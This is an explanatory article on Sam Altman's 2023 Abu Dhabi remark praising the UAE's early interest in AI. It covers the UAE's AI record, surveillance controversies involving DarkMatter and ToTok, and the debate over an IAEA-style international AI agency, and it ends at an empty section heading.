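# Sam Altman's 2023 remark that the UAE was talking about AI "before it was cool"

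## What Altman said in Abu Dhabi on 6 June 2023

On 6 June 2023, during a short stop on a world tour, Sam Altman told an audience in Abu Dhabi that the United Arab Emirates (UAE) "has been talking about AI since before it was cool". Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the US company that makes ChatGPT. At the same event he called for an international AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and said he hoped the UAE would play a part in the effort. He made the compliment in passing, but it reads differently now that OpenAI does business with Abu Dhabi on a very large scale.

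ChatGPT was then just over six months old. Altman said at the end of 2023 that OpenAI had expected "a medium deal", but the chatbot gained 100 million users within two months (Fortune, 2023). In May and June, Altman and an OpenAI team travelled to meet users, developers and politicians. OpenAI's *Insights from global conversations* (2023) reports that the trip covered 25 cities in 22 countries over four weeks. In Seoul, Altman acknowledged that he was on a "diplomatic mission", according to Business Insider's *Sam Altman is AI's compelling preacher* (2023).

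The Middle Eastern leg took barely three days. On Monday 5 June Altman spoke at Tel Aviv University and then flew to Amman, where more than 500 young Jordanians came to hear him, according to The Jordan Times' *Al Hussein Technical University Hosts OpenAI CEO Sam Altman, creator of ChatGPT* (2023). On Tuesday he gave a talk in Doha (QNA, *Qatar Foundation Organizes Lecture on AI's Future*, 2023) and went on to the UAE. He visited India and South Korea later that week.

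Altman's hosts in Abu Dhabi were Hub71, the city's government-backed start-up organisation, and Abu Dhabi Global Market, the financial free zone whose atrium served as the hall. The invitation, the U.S.-UAE Business Council's *A Conversation with Sam Altman* (2023), was to an hour-long open forum with questions from the audience. He therefore made the remark in an unscripted session rather than a prepared speech.

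### The wording

The sentence comes from Warner's *Sam Altman*, a news report that The National, an English-language newspaper in Abu Dhabi, published the same day. Warner puts only the words from "has been" to "cool" in quotation marks and supplies the subject, the UAE. The headline replaces the UAE with Abu Dhabi and "has been talking" with "was talking". Abu Dhabi is one of the UAE's seven emirates, so the headline narrows the compliment to the newspaper's home city, and nothing in the article supports that.

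Other outlets paraphrased the remark even more loosely. ProPakistani's *OpenAI CEO Lauds UAE For Talking About AI Before it Was Cool* dropped the "since", and its text described Altman as praising "early adoption of technology". The weekly newsletter Carrington, in *Sam Altman tour; UAE 'freight mobility grid'*, summarised the National story as praise for Abu Dhabi's "early focus on AI". Both phrases go further than Altman's remark, which was about *talking* about AI, something a government can do for years without building or adopting much. The wording "talked about AI before it was cool" is also a paraphrase and should not be quoted as Altman's words.

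No transcript of the forum appears to have been published, but Middle East AI News' *Sam Altman's Middle East tour* links to a one-hour video of it on LinkedIn. Warner seems to be the only original source for the remark in print. The Associated Press (AP) and two regional business magazines also covered the forum but left the remark out. One of the magazine articles, Fast Company Middle East's *Sam Altman, CEO of OpenAI, lauds UAE’s efforts to develop AI*, does support the general picture. It reports that Altman commended the country's "desire, commitment, and willingness to participate", words that Warner also reported.

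The exact wording is still uncertain, because reporters at this forum did not always write down the same words. In Warner's report, Altman says that the future of humanity "is decided by humanity", while Edge Middle East's report, *AI models are ‘tools not creatures’, says OpenAI’s Sam Altman*, has "is determined by humanity". In his answer about a stock market listing, one version has "public market investors" viewing OpenAI's decisions strangely and another has "most investors" looking at them strangely. The meaning is the same in each pair. The "cool" line could easily be off by a word too, though its meaning is probably right.

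### Who was to play a central role

Reports differ in important ways on what Altman said about the part his hosts might play in governing AI. In Warner's report, Altman hoped that "the region" could "play a central role in a global conversation" about developing safe AI. In AP's dispatch, which Euronews ran as *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls for an international agency*, he urges the world to come together and adds, "I hope this place can play a real role in this". These may be two remarks from different moments in the hour or two hearings of the same one, but only Warner's version mentions a "central" role, and it refers to the region's part in a conversation.

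Later reports combined the two. Edge Middle East inserted "[UAE]" after "this place", which is a fair guess, though Altman, speaking in Abu Dhabi, could also have meant the city or the Gulf. The Asia Business Daily's *Father of ChatGPT in UAE*, which cites AP among its sources, quoted the sentence as "I hope the UAE can play a central role". Neither Warner nor AP recorded that wording, though some of it may come from translation, since the newspaper is Korean.

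Andrew Jackson, chief executive of the Inception Institute of AI, was one of the speakers who opened for Altman. AP identified the institute as a company of G42, the Abu Dhabi AI company controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser. Jackson introduced himself as representing the country's "AI ecosystem", called it "a political powerhouse" and declared that "we will be central to AI regulation globally". Altman, a visitor, expressed a hope about the UAE rather than a prediction, and he did not endorse Jackson's claim in any of the reports.

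He came closer to it eight months later, in February 2024, when he spoke by video link to the World Governments Summit in Dubai. After again raising the idea of a global watchdog, he named the UAE as a possible leader. Combs (2024), in *AI poised to change world 'like mobile phones did'*, quotes him as saying that the country "would be well-positioned to be a leader in the discussions". Fortune (2024) has "would be set up to be a leader" in the same sentence, which is another reason not to rely on single words. Even then he was speaking of discussions, and a statement from 2024 cannot establish what "this place" meant in 2023.

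### The rest of the hour

Much of the forum was not about the UAE. Someone asked whether the "singularity" was near, meaning the point at which AI escapes human influence and rapidly changes society. Altman answered, "I think we're close enough," according to Edge Middle East. He added that "these are tools and not creatures that we're building" and that it would be a mistake to take humans out of the loop. Warner read this as a softening, since a week earlier Altman had signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The softening was partial at most. AP reported that in the same hour he also said "We face existential risk", and he described his message as nuanced, saying that the technology was not that dangerous yet but could quickly become so.

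Altman told founders who wanted advice to "Go all in on AI", and warned them that the AI label would soon stop setting a company apart, just as having a mobile app had stopped doing so. He expected new kinds of jobs that nobody could yet imagine. He declined to guess about GPT-10, six versions ahead of the model OpenAI then sold, except to say that it was more than a decade away.

He also denied that OpenAI had threatened to leave the European Union over its draft AI law. "We did not threaten to leave the EU," he said, adding that the company had only said it would not break the law if it could not comply with it. Two weeks earlier, at University College London, he had said of the draft rules, "If we can comply, we will, and if we can't, we'll cease operating", according to ITPro's *Sam Altman reverses threat to ‘leave Europe’ over AI regulations*. The EU commissioner Thierry Breton replied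 that Europe's rules were not negotiable, and on 26 May Altman tweeted that OpenAI had "no plans to leave". DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023) called this a U-turn. His denial in Abu Dhabi is accurate only if a conditional warning does not count as a threat. Warner wrote that Altman used the forum to "walk back" his earlier comments, which seems right.

Altman answered more bluntly when asked about a stock market listing. According to Shin (2023), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI won’t go public now*, he expected that a company developing superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability in most fields, would have to make choices that shareholders would find very strange. He did not want them to sue him over those choices, but he gave no example of one. He also said he held no equity in OpenAI because he wanted to be "non-conflicted".

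### Meetings and press

Altman also met privately that day with Eric Xing, president of Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, to discuss collaboration. Xing later wrote on LinkedIn that he looked forward to working with him. Altman had another private meeting with the UAE's finance minister, Sheikh Maktoum bin Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, who is also First Deputy Ruler of Dubai. The Government of Dubai's notice, *Maktoum bin Mohammed meets with CEO of company behind ChatGPT* (2023), lists four senior officials as present, including the AI minister, Omar Al Olama. It says the two sides discussed "ways to bolster partnerships" between the government and OpenAI, but mentions no agreement. Middle East AI News found that Altman signed no deals and confirmed no partnerships on the whole regional leg of his trip, and said journalists had to base their stories on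 his comments about technology or his compliments to the places he visited.

The National led with Altman's praise for the UAE and his hope for the region, and Fast Company Middle East also put the praise in its headline. AP opened with "existential risk" and the proposed international agency, and newspapers abroad followed AP, as in TribLive's *OpenAI CEO suggests international agency like UN’s nuclear watchdog could oversee AI* (2023). AP's reporter also noted that the UAE was an autocracy with a record of surveillance, which the local coverage did not mention. Amer Aidi, Hub71's head of marketing and operations, told The National that it was "a tremendous honour" to have Altman there.

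Since the quotation rests on The National, the newspaper's owner is relevant. It belongs to International Media Investments (IMI), which bought it in 2016 from the state-owned Abu Dhabi Media. IMI sits under an investment vehicle that Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed Al Nahyan controls; he is a vice president of the UAE and a brother of the Sheikh Tahnoun behind G42. State Media Monitor's *International Media Investments (IMI)* (2025) classes the group as captured by the state. The profile notes that no formal editorial orders are on public record, but describes The National as a professional newspaper that avoids sensitive subjects, Emirati leadership above all. (IMI also has a minority stake in Euronews, which nonetheless ran AP's criticism of the UAE in full.)

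Such an owner gives the newspaper a motive to put a compliment in the headline, but that is a poor reason to suspect that the quotation was invented. Altman was speaking to a full hall, on camera, and the remark is much like what he said elsewhere that week. The National repeated the line in its report on the Dubai summit of February 2024, where Combs quoted Altman as having said the UAE "had been talking about AI since before it was cool", with the tense changed inside the quotation marks. The same paragraph replaced "the region" with the Middle East and North Africa and omitted the "global conversation".

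### What he told other hosts

Altman gave generous praise almost everywhere he went. On the Monday he told Israel's president, Isaac Herzog, "I am sure Israel will play a huge role". Scheer, in *OpenAI CEO sees 'huge' Israeli role in reducing risks from the technology*, took this to mean a role in reducing AI's dangers, although Altman had just been talking about the technology's benefits. At Tel Aviv University he praised the country's "talent density" and its entrepreneurs' drive, according to The Australian Jewish News' *Israel will have 'huge role' to play in AI revolution*.

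The day after Abu Dhabi, Altman said in India that, with a G20 summit coming up under its presidency, the country "can play a huge role in global conversation" about regulation (Singh, 2023, *'India has really embraced ChatGPT,' says OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*). Warner reported him saying almost the same thing about the Gulf. *OpenAI’s Sam Altman says governments should back A.I. research* (Phartiyal, 2023) gave a stronger version of the India remark, in which the country can play a major role in "shaping global AI regulations" rather than in a conversation about them. Two days later, in Seoul, Altman told President Yoon Suk Yeol that he hoped Korea would "play a leading role" in setting international norms, according to the English text of *President Yoon meets with Sam Altman, CEO of OpenAI* (lee).

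Compared with these, Altman's hope that "this place" would play a real role was hardly specific to the UAE. He expressed a version of it in Israel, India and South Korea within five days, and in India he could tie it to a summit. The "cool" remark is more specific because it makes a claim about the country's past that a reader can check. The most similar remark is a compliment he gave a room of Korean start-ups on 9 June, reported in The Korea Times' *President Yoon, OpenAI CEO discuss ways to enhance AI cooperation* (2023). He counted Korea among the places that had adopted OpenAI's products "the earliest" and used them most creatively, whereas he credited the UAE with an early interest in AI itself.

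## Was the UAE early to AI?

Altman did not say when AI became cool. The natural reading is that it did so when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In that case he was right, because the UAE had a national AI strategy and a minister for AI five years earlier, by the end of October 2017. But governments were already competing over AI by then, and at least two larger countries had announced strategies earlier that year. The UAE also talked about AI for several years before it built much.

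### The record from 2017

Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the UAE's prime minister and ruler of Dubai, announced the country's AI strategy in mid-October 2017. In the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' notice, *His Highness Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid launches UAE Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2017), he called AI "the new wave after the Smart Government" (the country's programme of online public services). Much of the notice is about using AI to run the state, for example to predict traffic accidents and cut paperwork. On 19 October he named a new cabinet, with Omar Al Olama, aged 27, as minister of state for AI, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Minister for AI appointed in the UAE*.

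The UAE was among the first countries with a national AI strategy, about seven months behind Canada. Canada's federal budget of March 2017 set aside C$125 million for one, mostly to support research, and in July China's State Council published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. France and Germany followed in 2018. The ministry declared the UAE's strategy the first of its kind "in the region and the entire world", which is wrong if "its kind" means national AI strategies. In the same sentence, however, the ministry said the strategy was meant to "promote government performance", and a plan centred on the state's own services may well have been unusual. Al Olama's official biography, the UAE Cabinet's *His Excellency Omar bin Sultan Al Olama*, omits this qualification and calls the strategy "the first of its kind globally".

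The UAE has a better claim to having appointed the first AI minister. The biography calls Al Olama the world's first, as did The Jerusalem Post at the time, and nobody seems to have named an earlier one. But the plan behind the post took longer. The cabinet set up an AI council in March 2018 and approved a detailed strategy only in April 2019, according to Lexis' *The UAE at the Forefront of the National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2031* (2019).

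That document, the UAE Government's *UAE National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2031*, fits Altman's description of the UAE as "talking" about AI rather well. The first of its eight objectives is to "build a reputation as an AI destination", with a brand called UAI, while research is sixth and data seventh. The foreword promises up to 335 billion dirhams (about $91 billion) in extra growth, a figure that assumes every industry automates everything it technically can. A few pages later, the strategy cites an outside estimate that annual AI spending across the Middle East and Africa would reach about 420 million dirhams by 2021. It also lists a second global roundtable and an intergovernmental panel, both on governing AI. The UAE was thus discussing international oversight, Altman's main theme in Abu Dhabi, some years before ChatGPT.

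### From talking to building

The UAE's 2019 AI strategy distinguished a nation that "adopts AI" from one that is "building and exporting it", and put the UAE in the first group. By June 2023 the country had begun to move into the second.

Abu Dhabi announced Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence on 16 October 2019, in PR Newswire's *Abu Dhabi Announces the Establishment of the World's First Graduate Level AI* (2019). Times Higher Education's *UAE claims world first with AI-focused university* (2019) attributed the "world's first" claim to the country itself. The interim president was an emeritus professor from Oxford, and the trustees included AI experts from universities in the United States and China. The university held its first graduation more than three years later, on 30 January 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out. PR Newswire's *World's first AI university,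 Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reported 52 graduates from 24 countries, of whom 91% were to stay in the UAE, a good retention rate but fewer than 50 people.

G42 grew much faster. By its own account, it started in 2018 with 30 people and had more than 22,000 by its fifth anniversary, all of them "AI experts, engineers, and visionaries". This is hard to believe. The company bought a data centre operator and two other technology firms in 2020, and in 2023 it joined the state investor Mubadala in creating what it called the largest healthcare company in the Middle East, so the total probably includes many hospital staff. Until then, much of G42's work was applying AI, for instance in oil and gas software, driverless taxis and computer vision for public safety at Expo 2020 in Dubai.

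The strongest evidence that the country was building AI before ChatGPT is a language model called Noor. The Technology Innovation Institute (2022), a government research centre in Abu Dhabi, launched it on 13 April 2022 and described it as the world's largest Arabic language model. It had 10 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, compared with 175 billion for OpenAI's GPT-3 from 2020.

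The institute's better-known Falcon models came slightly too late to count as early. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues, 2023) dates the first work on the software to August 2022 and the start of training to December, just after ChatGPT's release. The institute unveiled Falcon in March 2023 and opened the 40-billion-parameter version to researchers and businesses in late May (Gulf Business, *Abu Dhabi's TII unveils its Falcon 40B AI model open source*, 25 May 2023). On 31 May, six days before Altman's visit, it dropped the royalties, as it announced in *UAE's Falcon 40B is now Royalty Free* (2023).

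In the same announcement, the institute said that Falcon 40B ranked first in the world on the leaderboard of Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The leaderboard covered only openly available models, so OpenAI's were not on it. Almazrouei and colleagues made a more modest comparison, judging Falcon 40B closest in performance to Chinchilla, which Google's DeepMind had described in March 2022. So when Altman arrived, the UAE had one of the best openly available models, about a year behind those of the leading laboratories.

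It had made that model with a lot of foreign help. The institute trained Falcon 40B through Amazon's cloud service on 384 A100 chips, which were designed by the US company Nvidia. For expertise it turned to LightOn, a company based in Paris (MultiLingual, *NOOR, the new largest NLP model for the Arabic language*). The two signed an agreement in December 2021 under which the institute would draw on LightOn's "know-how in large language models" (Technology Innovation Institute, *TII, LightOn Partner to Build NOOR Platform for Exascale Computing*, 2021). The partnership continued after Noor. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (Penedo, Malartic and colleagues, 2023), which describes how the team gathered Falcon's training text, lists LightOn as the employer of five of its nine authors. Foreign staff are normal in the UAE, where foreigners make up most of the population. Relying on another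 company's expertise and on American compute (the processing power used to train and run AI) is a bigger limitation, and US controls on chip exports later made the reliance on American compute a diplomatic matter.

In 2023, the UAE ranked 37th of 166 countries in a United Nations index of readiness for new technologies, a more modest position than its announcements suggested. It had risen five places and was first among Arab states. The Abu Dhabi Media Office proudly cited the ranking in its release on Falcon. The index covers more than AI, so it is only weak evidence of the country's standing in language models.

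The institute's more recent Falcon-H1 Arabic models have at most 34 billion parameters, but in its own tests they beat Meta and Alibaba models with more than 70 billion, according to Middle East AI News' *TII announces new Arabic AI model family*. The Meta and Alibaba models date from 2024, and the tests were only in Arabic, which the larger companies have had less reason to focus on.

### Spyware, speech and DarkMatter

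The main criticism of the UAE as a partner in AI comes from AP's dispatch in Euronews, which said the country "offers the flip side of the risks of AI". Its rulers tightly control speech, and rights groups warn that the UAE and other Gulf governments regularly use spyware on activists and journalists. AP also noted that G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, had for years run a subsidiary of DarkMatter, an Emirati security firm, and that G42 owned a calling app that was reportedly a spying tool.

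Faisal Al Bannai founded DarkMatter in 2014, according to Gulf Business' *Faisal Al Bannai*. The next year Xiao, who had been chief technology officer of the US software company MicroStrategy, became head of DarkMatter's subsidiary Pegasus, The Wire China reported. (This Pegasus is not the Israeli spyware of the same name.) Late in 2015 DarkMatter took over Project Raven, a hacking operation that former US intelligence staff had been running for the UAE through an American contractor. *Prosecuting Project Raven* (Van Grack and Folio, 2021) recounts the operation's history, drawing much of it from a Reuters investigation. Nine former members told Reuters that the operation first targeted Islamic State and later also targeted foreign governments, reporters and human rights activists.

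In September 2021 three of the Americans made a deal with US prosecutors over their work for DarkMatter. They admitted the conduct, which included helping the firm break into phones without the owners clicking on anything, and agreed to pay fines. In return the government would drop the charges after three years. Their admissions leave no reasonable doubt that the hacking took place, but the list of targets depends on what former staff told reporters. Xiao was not one of the three, and Van Grack and Folio do not mention him. He held a senior job in the same group during his years at Pegasus, which is a fair reason to ask questions but does not show that he took part in the hacking.

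AP did not mention that Al Bannai, DarkMatter's founder, later became secretary-general of the Advanced Technology Research Council, the Abu Dhabi body that oversees the Technology Innovation Institute. The Abu Dhabi Media Office quotes him in that role in its Falcon release, and his profile at United Arab Emirates University lists DarkMatter among the companies he founded. By the time of Altman's visit, he led the council behind Falcon, and a former DarkMatter executive led G42.

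### ToTok and the replies

The calling app, ToTok, appeared in 2019. Millions of people downloaded it within months, largely because the UAE blocked calls on WhatsApp, Skype and similar services but allowed them on ToTok. On 22 December 2019, The New York Times reported that the Emirati government used the app to try to track every conversation, movement and relationship of its users. The article, which The Independent republished, cited the Times's own investigation and US officials familiar with a classified intelligence assessment. It said the developer, Breej Holding, was most likely a front company affiliated with DarkMatter. Google and Apple had by then removed ToTok from their stores.

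In January 2020, AP reported that company records listed G42 as ToTok's sole shareholder, in an article the Daily Herald ran as *Co-creator defends suspected UAE spying app called ToTok*. The records of ToTok and Breej had disappeared from the public database of Abu Dhabi Global Market, which later co-hosted Altman, and reappeared after AP asked about them. A spokeswoman blamed a "data migration" problem.

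Everyone involved who replied denied wrongdoing, though the denials do not all answer the same question:

- The Emirati government declined to comment to The New York Times. Officials later insisted that they "prohibit any kind of data breach and unlawful interception".
- G42 told AP that it "has no connection to DarkMatter, whatsoever", and did not respond to further questions.
- DarkMatter denied any part in developing or distributing the app, in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Response from DarkMatter* (2020).
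- Giacomo Ziani, ToTok's co-founder, denied that the company collected conversations and said he knew nothing of any ties to Emirati intelligence.

G42's statement is hard to reconcile with its chief executive's career, unless G42 meant only that neither company owned the other. BuzzFeed News' *To Build Its COVID-19 Task Force, Las Vegas Partnered With A Company* reported that the two shared a number of staff, including Xiao. The statement also did not address ToTok.

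Ziani had a better argument in the findings of Patrick Wardle, a former hacker for the US National Security Agency, who examined the app for The New York Times and found that it "simply does what it claims to do". But Wardle thought the approach was clever because users had already agreed to give ToTok access to their microphone, pictures and location, so the app would need no hidden code to be useful to a spy. The technical evidence is therefore consistent with both accounts. G42's shareholding is well documented, but the claim that user data went to Emirati intelligence is plausible but not proved, because it rests on anonymous officials and an assessment that the public cannot read.

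Later accounts go further than AP's finding that Xiao's company held the shares. A report by minority staff of the US Senate Banking Committee, from 2025 or later, says Xiao personally ran the app.

### Early is not the same as well governed

Altman's compliment is about timing, and it can be true even if the UAE governs AI badly. Good governance depends on other things, such as whether people can find out how the state uses the technology, object in public and get a harmful use stopped. In the UAE, strong government control may explain both the early start and the poor governance. The 2019 strategy lists "a strong government and government-owned commercial sector" as an advantage for trying out AI. A government with that much control can move quickly because few people are able to refuse. Ziani said, for example, that telecoms regulators had approved ToTok rapidly, while better-known rivals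 stayed blocked. If the spying allegation is true, the app was both an early, successful piece of technology policy and an abuse of power.

AP also argued that limits on speech distort the information that systems like ChatGPT learn from. This criticism is weaker for Emirati models, because Penedo and colleagues built Falcon's main dataset from English pages collected across the whole web. Emirati censorship would mostly affect what the model could learn about the UAE. The distortion matters more for people in the UAE who use such systems and cannot safely publish a correction.

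The criticism is a stronger objection to Altman's hope that the UAE would help govern AI. A state's record on surveillance is relevant to whether other countries should trust it to help oversee the technology, but not to when it took up AI.

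## The proposal for an international AI agency

In Abu Dhabi, Altman argued briefly for an agency. AI is "not that dangerous today but it can get dangerous fast", he said, according to AP's dispatch in Euronews. The world had agreed to "put some guard rails" around nuclear technology, and he thought it could do the same for AI and still enjoy the benefits. Treaties take years, so if AI could become dangerous within months, governments would have to start work before the danger is plain. But this argument about timing doesn't show that the new body should resemble the IAEA, and Altman didn't explain in any of the reports who would join it, pay for it or enforce its decisions.

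### The idea in May 2023

Altman had been calling for regulation for three weeks by then. On 16 May 2023 he told a US Senate subcommittee that governments should require licences and tests before companies release AI models, according to DW's *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony*. Fortune (2025) reported that he wanted a new federal agency to license and audit the models. In its summary of the hearing, the law firm Pillsbury also noted calls for an international regulator modelled on the IAEA.

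Omar Al Olama, the UAE's AI minister, made the nuclear comparison in the same week. He told a forum run by The National (2023) that "the world knows" when a country starts enriching uranium to weapons grade, whether or not the country admits it, and that AI needed "the same level of oversight". He called for a global coalition because the UAE could write the best rules and still suffer if AI went wrong in China, the United States or Britain. He also said countries could not wait for business leaders to work out a plan with lawmakers, and the newspaper gave Altman as an example of such a leader.

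The fullest version of the proposal appeared on 22 May 2023 in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, which Altman wrote with his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. They thought the world would "eventually need something like an IAEA" for superintelligence. An international authority would oversee any project above a certain level of capability or compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict how widely a developer deploys a system. Tracking compute and energy use might make this workable. Companies could adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily, and individual countries could then make them law.

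The post also proposed limiting the agency to existential risk and leaving individual countries to decide questions such as what an AI may say. It said companies and open-source projects should remain free to build models below the threshold without licences or audits. The three founders considered the risks of existing systems comparable to those of other internet technologies, so the agency would have had no power over anything OpenAI was then selling.

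Warner wrote that Altman "echoed" Al Olama's idea in Abu Dhabi, but nothing suggests that OpenAI got the idea from the UAE. Al Olama spoke three days before OpenAI published its post, but Altman had already pointed to the IAEA as a precedent at the Senate hearing on 16 May.

### How the IAEA works

The IAEA can inspect only what states have agreed to let it inspect. Under its statute, opened for signature in October 1956, the agency applies safeguards to projects it has assisted and to other activities when the states concerned ask. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 made safeguards compulsory for most of the world by requiring every member without nuclear weapons to conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. In exchange for giving up nuclear weapons, these countries get access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament. *The Open-Weight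 Paradox* (2026) discusses this bargain as a possible model for AI. The treaty does not require its five nuclear powers to accept safeguards. They make voluntary offers, and the agency checks selected facilities, as Nuclear Engineering International reported of its work in 2024.

A state with a full agreement must declare its entire inventory of certain nuclear materials and the related facilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026). According to the IAEA's overview of safeguards, inspectors check the declaration by auditing a plant's records, measuring its stock and taking environmental samples, and they rely on seals and cameras between visits. Some states have also accepted an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, usually at 24 hours' notice, to look for undeclared material.

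The IAEA also needs to know how much missing material matters. For plutonium, it uses 8 kilograms, which it calls a "significant quantity". Its safeguards glossary defines this as roughly the amount at which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out.

If a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 20 and ships out 30, it should have 90 left. If inspectors measure 89.8, the gap may be a measuring error, but if they measure 82, a significant quantity is missing. A thief could also take 700 grams a month, or 8.4 kilograms over the year, so inspectors have to check the totals for the whole period as well as watch for one large theft. How often they need to inspect depends on the form of the material. By the glossary's estimate, a state with everything else ready could turn plutonium metal into bomb parts in seven to ten days, but would need one to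 three months if the plutonium was still in used reactor fuel.

The IAEA's 8-kilogram threshold reflects budgets as well as physics. Moore (2025) points out in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms. If the IAEA did the same, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and it is already chronically short of money. An AI agency would also have to consider its budget when setting thresholds.

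When inspectors find a violation, they report it to the director general, who passes the report to the agency's Board of Governors. The board calls on the state to correct the violation and informs all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. It can also cut off assistance, ask for materials back and recommend suspending the state's membership rights, but it cannot force its way into a building.

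Iran shows how little this can achieve against a determined state. Inspectors have had no access to its key nuclear sites since Israel and the United States bombed some of them in June 2025. Gauquelin and Zappei (2026) reported in *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council* that the board voted by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to refer the country to the Security Council on 9 September 2026. Observers saw the vote as largely symbolic, because Russia and China can veto sanctions. Before the strikes Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, more than ten significant quantities by the agency's measure. What has happened to it since is uncertain, so Al Olama's "the world knows" was too optimistic even about uranium.

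### Carrying the model over to AI

The most detailed defence of the idea comes from Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, a paper written in September 2024 at the University of Cambridge. Each step of the nuclear system has a counterpart in it:

- **Threshold:** closer scrutiny would begin at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training, about five times what Belfield gives for OpenAI's GPT-4.
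- **Declaration:** a company would notify its government before a training run above that size, and might later need approval.
- **Verification:** auditors would receive usage reports from the largest data centres and could send coded challenges to random chips. A chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with a run that nobody had declared. On-site inspections could follow.
- **Deployment:** regulators could hold back a model until independent tests showed it to be acceptably safe.
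- **Penalty:** countries without a certified system of regulation could not import advanced chips.

The last of these might work better than anything the IAEA has. Belfield notes that only one to three companies in the world can carry out many of the steps in making AI chips, whereas each of the sensitive goods on the nuclear suppliers' list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Large training runs are also hard to hide. Belfield expected the biggest run of 2030 to need 5 gigawatts of power, as much as the whole campus that Abu Dhabi has since planned. If so, the UAE would be one of the places inspectors most needed to visit.

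Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis, two specialists in security and technology, had rejected the analogy three weeks after Altman's visit in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023). They argued that nobody can build a nuclear weapon without special materials, which leave traces that inspectors can detect in tiny amounts. AI, by contrast, is essentially software with countless ordinary uses, and open-source releases make it even harder to contain. Belfield answers that this is true of the finished model but not of the training, which takes enormous amounts of equipment and energy.

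Both points are right, so an agency would have to act before a model was published or stolen. Inspectors could watch a training run in a data centre, but watching the data centre would achieve little after that. The agency would therefore depend on good security inside the AI companies. When Belfield wrote, none of them had reached the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, at which a company could probably keep out organised cybercriminals.

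A harder problem is what the inspectors would measure. Eight kilograms of plutonium is dangerous in itself, but the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model is only a proxy for what the model can do. If developers learn to get the same ability from less computing, dangerous models will fall below the threshold. Belfield accepts that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would weaken the case for the scheme. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) takes the objection further. An inspector can count centrifuges without being able to build one, but anyone checking what an AI system can do has to be as capable as the system, and no human could be as capable as a superintelligence. An agency could still count chips, so it would probably find it easier to establish that a large training run was taking place than to establish whether the resulting model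 was safe.

Private companies lead in AI, but this is less of an obstacle than it looks, because the IAEA already inspects sites run by companies under agreements with their governments. Their lead does create a risk that the companies will shape the rules. *The Open-Weight Paradox* lists such capture among the dangers for any AI agency, and here one of the companies to be inspected had drafted the outline.

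Getting countries to consent is the more serious difficulty. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty places much stricter obligations on countries without nuclear weapons than on those that have them. An AI agency on the same terms would inspect the UAE thoroughly but the United States and China only where they volunteered, even though those two countries have most of the leading developers. To serve Altman's purpose, the agency would need stronger rights over the leading powers than the IAEA has ever had.

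Critics also doubted that governments could agree in time. *Every Country Is on Its Own on AI* (2023), published by the Washington think tank CNAS, called a body fast enough to keep up with AI "likely a pipe dream". Afina and Lewis added that fear of nuclear war had driven states to act after Hiroshima, whereas in 2023 there was no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI. They preferred an approval process like the US drug regulator's and an international scientific panel like the one on climate change. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) defends the IAEA's record of detecting violations, citing Iran's undeclared enrichment plants in the early 2000s and North Korea's false declarations in the 1990s. But the nuclear model has been better at finding violations than at ending them, and North Korea expelled the inspectors, as Quartz recalled when OpenAI published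 its plan.

### The lobbying dispute

Two weeks after the Abu Dhabi forum, Time magazine accused OpenAI of privately working against regulation. Citing European Commission documents, Perrigo (2023) reported in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* that the company had pressed officials in 2022 not to class general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as "high risk" under the EU's AI Act, which would have brought strict duties on transparency and human oversight. In a September 2022 paper, OpenAI also opposed an amendment that would have applied the label to systems whose text or images people could mistake for human work. The version the European Parliament approved in June 2023 contained neither provision and put lighter duties on the makers of large models. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group, said, "They got what they asked for."

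OpenAI replied that it had sent the paper at the request of EU policymakers, to explain how it deployed its systems safely and to comment on the draft at the time. It said it supported the EU's goal of safe AI tools.

The documents show that OpenAI lobbied and that the text changed in the direction it wanted, but not that OpenAI caused the change, because Microsoft and Google had lobbied for much the same thing. The dates also complicate the charge of saying one thing in public and another in private. The paper predated Altman's Senate testimony by eight months, and by the time of his tour he was openly criticising the draft. In May 2023 he said that it "would be overregulating", according to DW. Two weeks later, in Abu Dhabi, he said "I think regulation in Europe is good" in an answer denying that he had threatened to leave.

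OpenAI could hold both positions without contradiction, since it wanted strict control of future superintelligence and light regulation of its existing products. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, another campaign group, complained to Time that OpenAI asked politicians to regulate it but objected when they proposed making its own safety measures the legal minimum. His complaint also applies to the agency, because supporting a distant regulator demands little of a company, while the European law might soon have bound OpenAI.

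### What Altman offered the UAE

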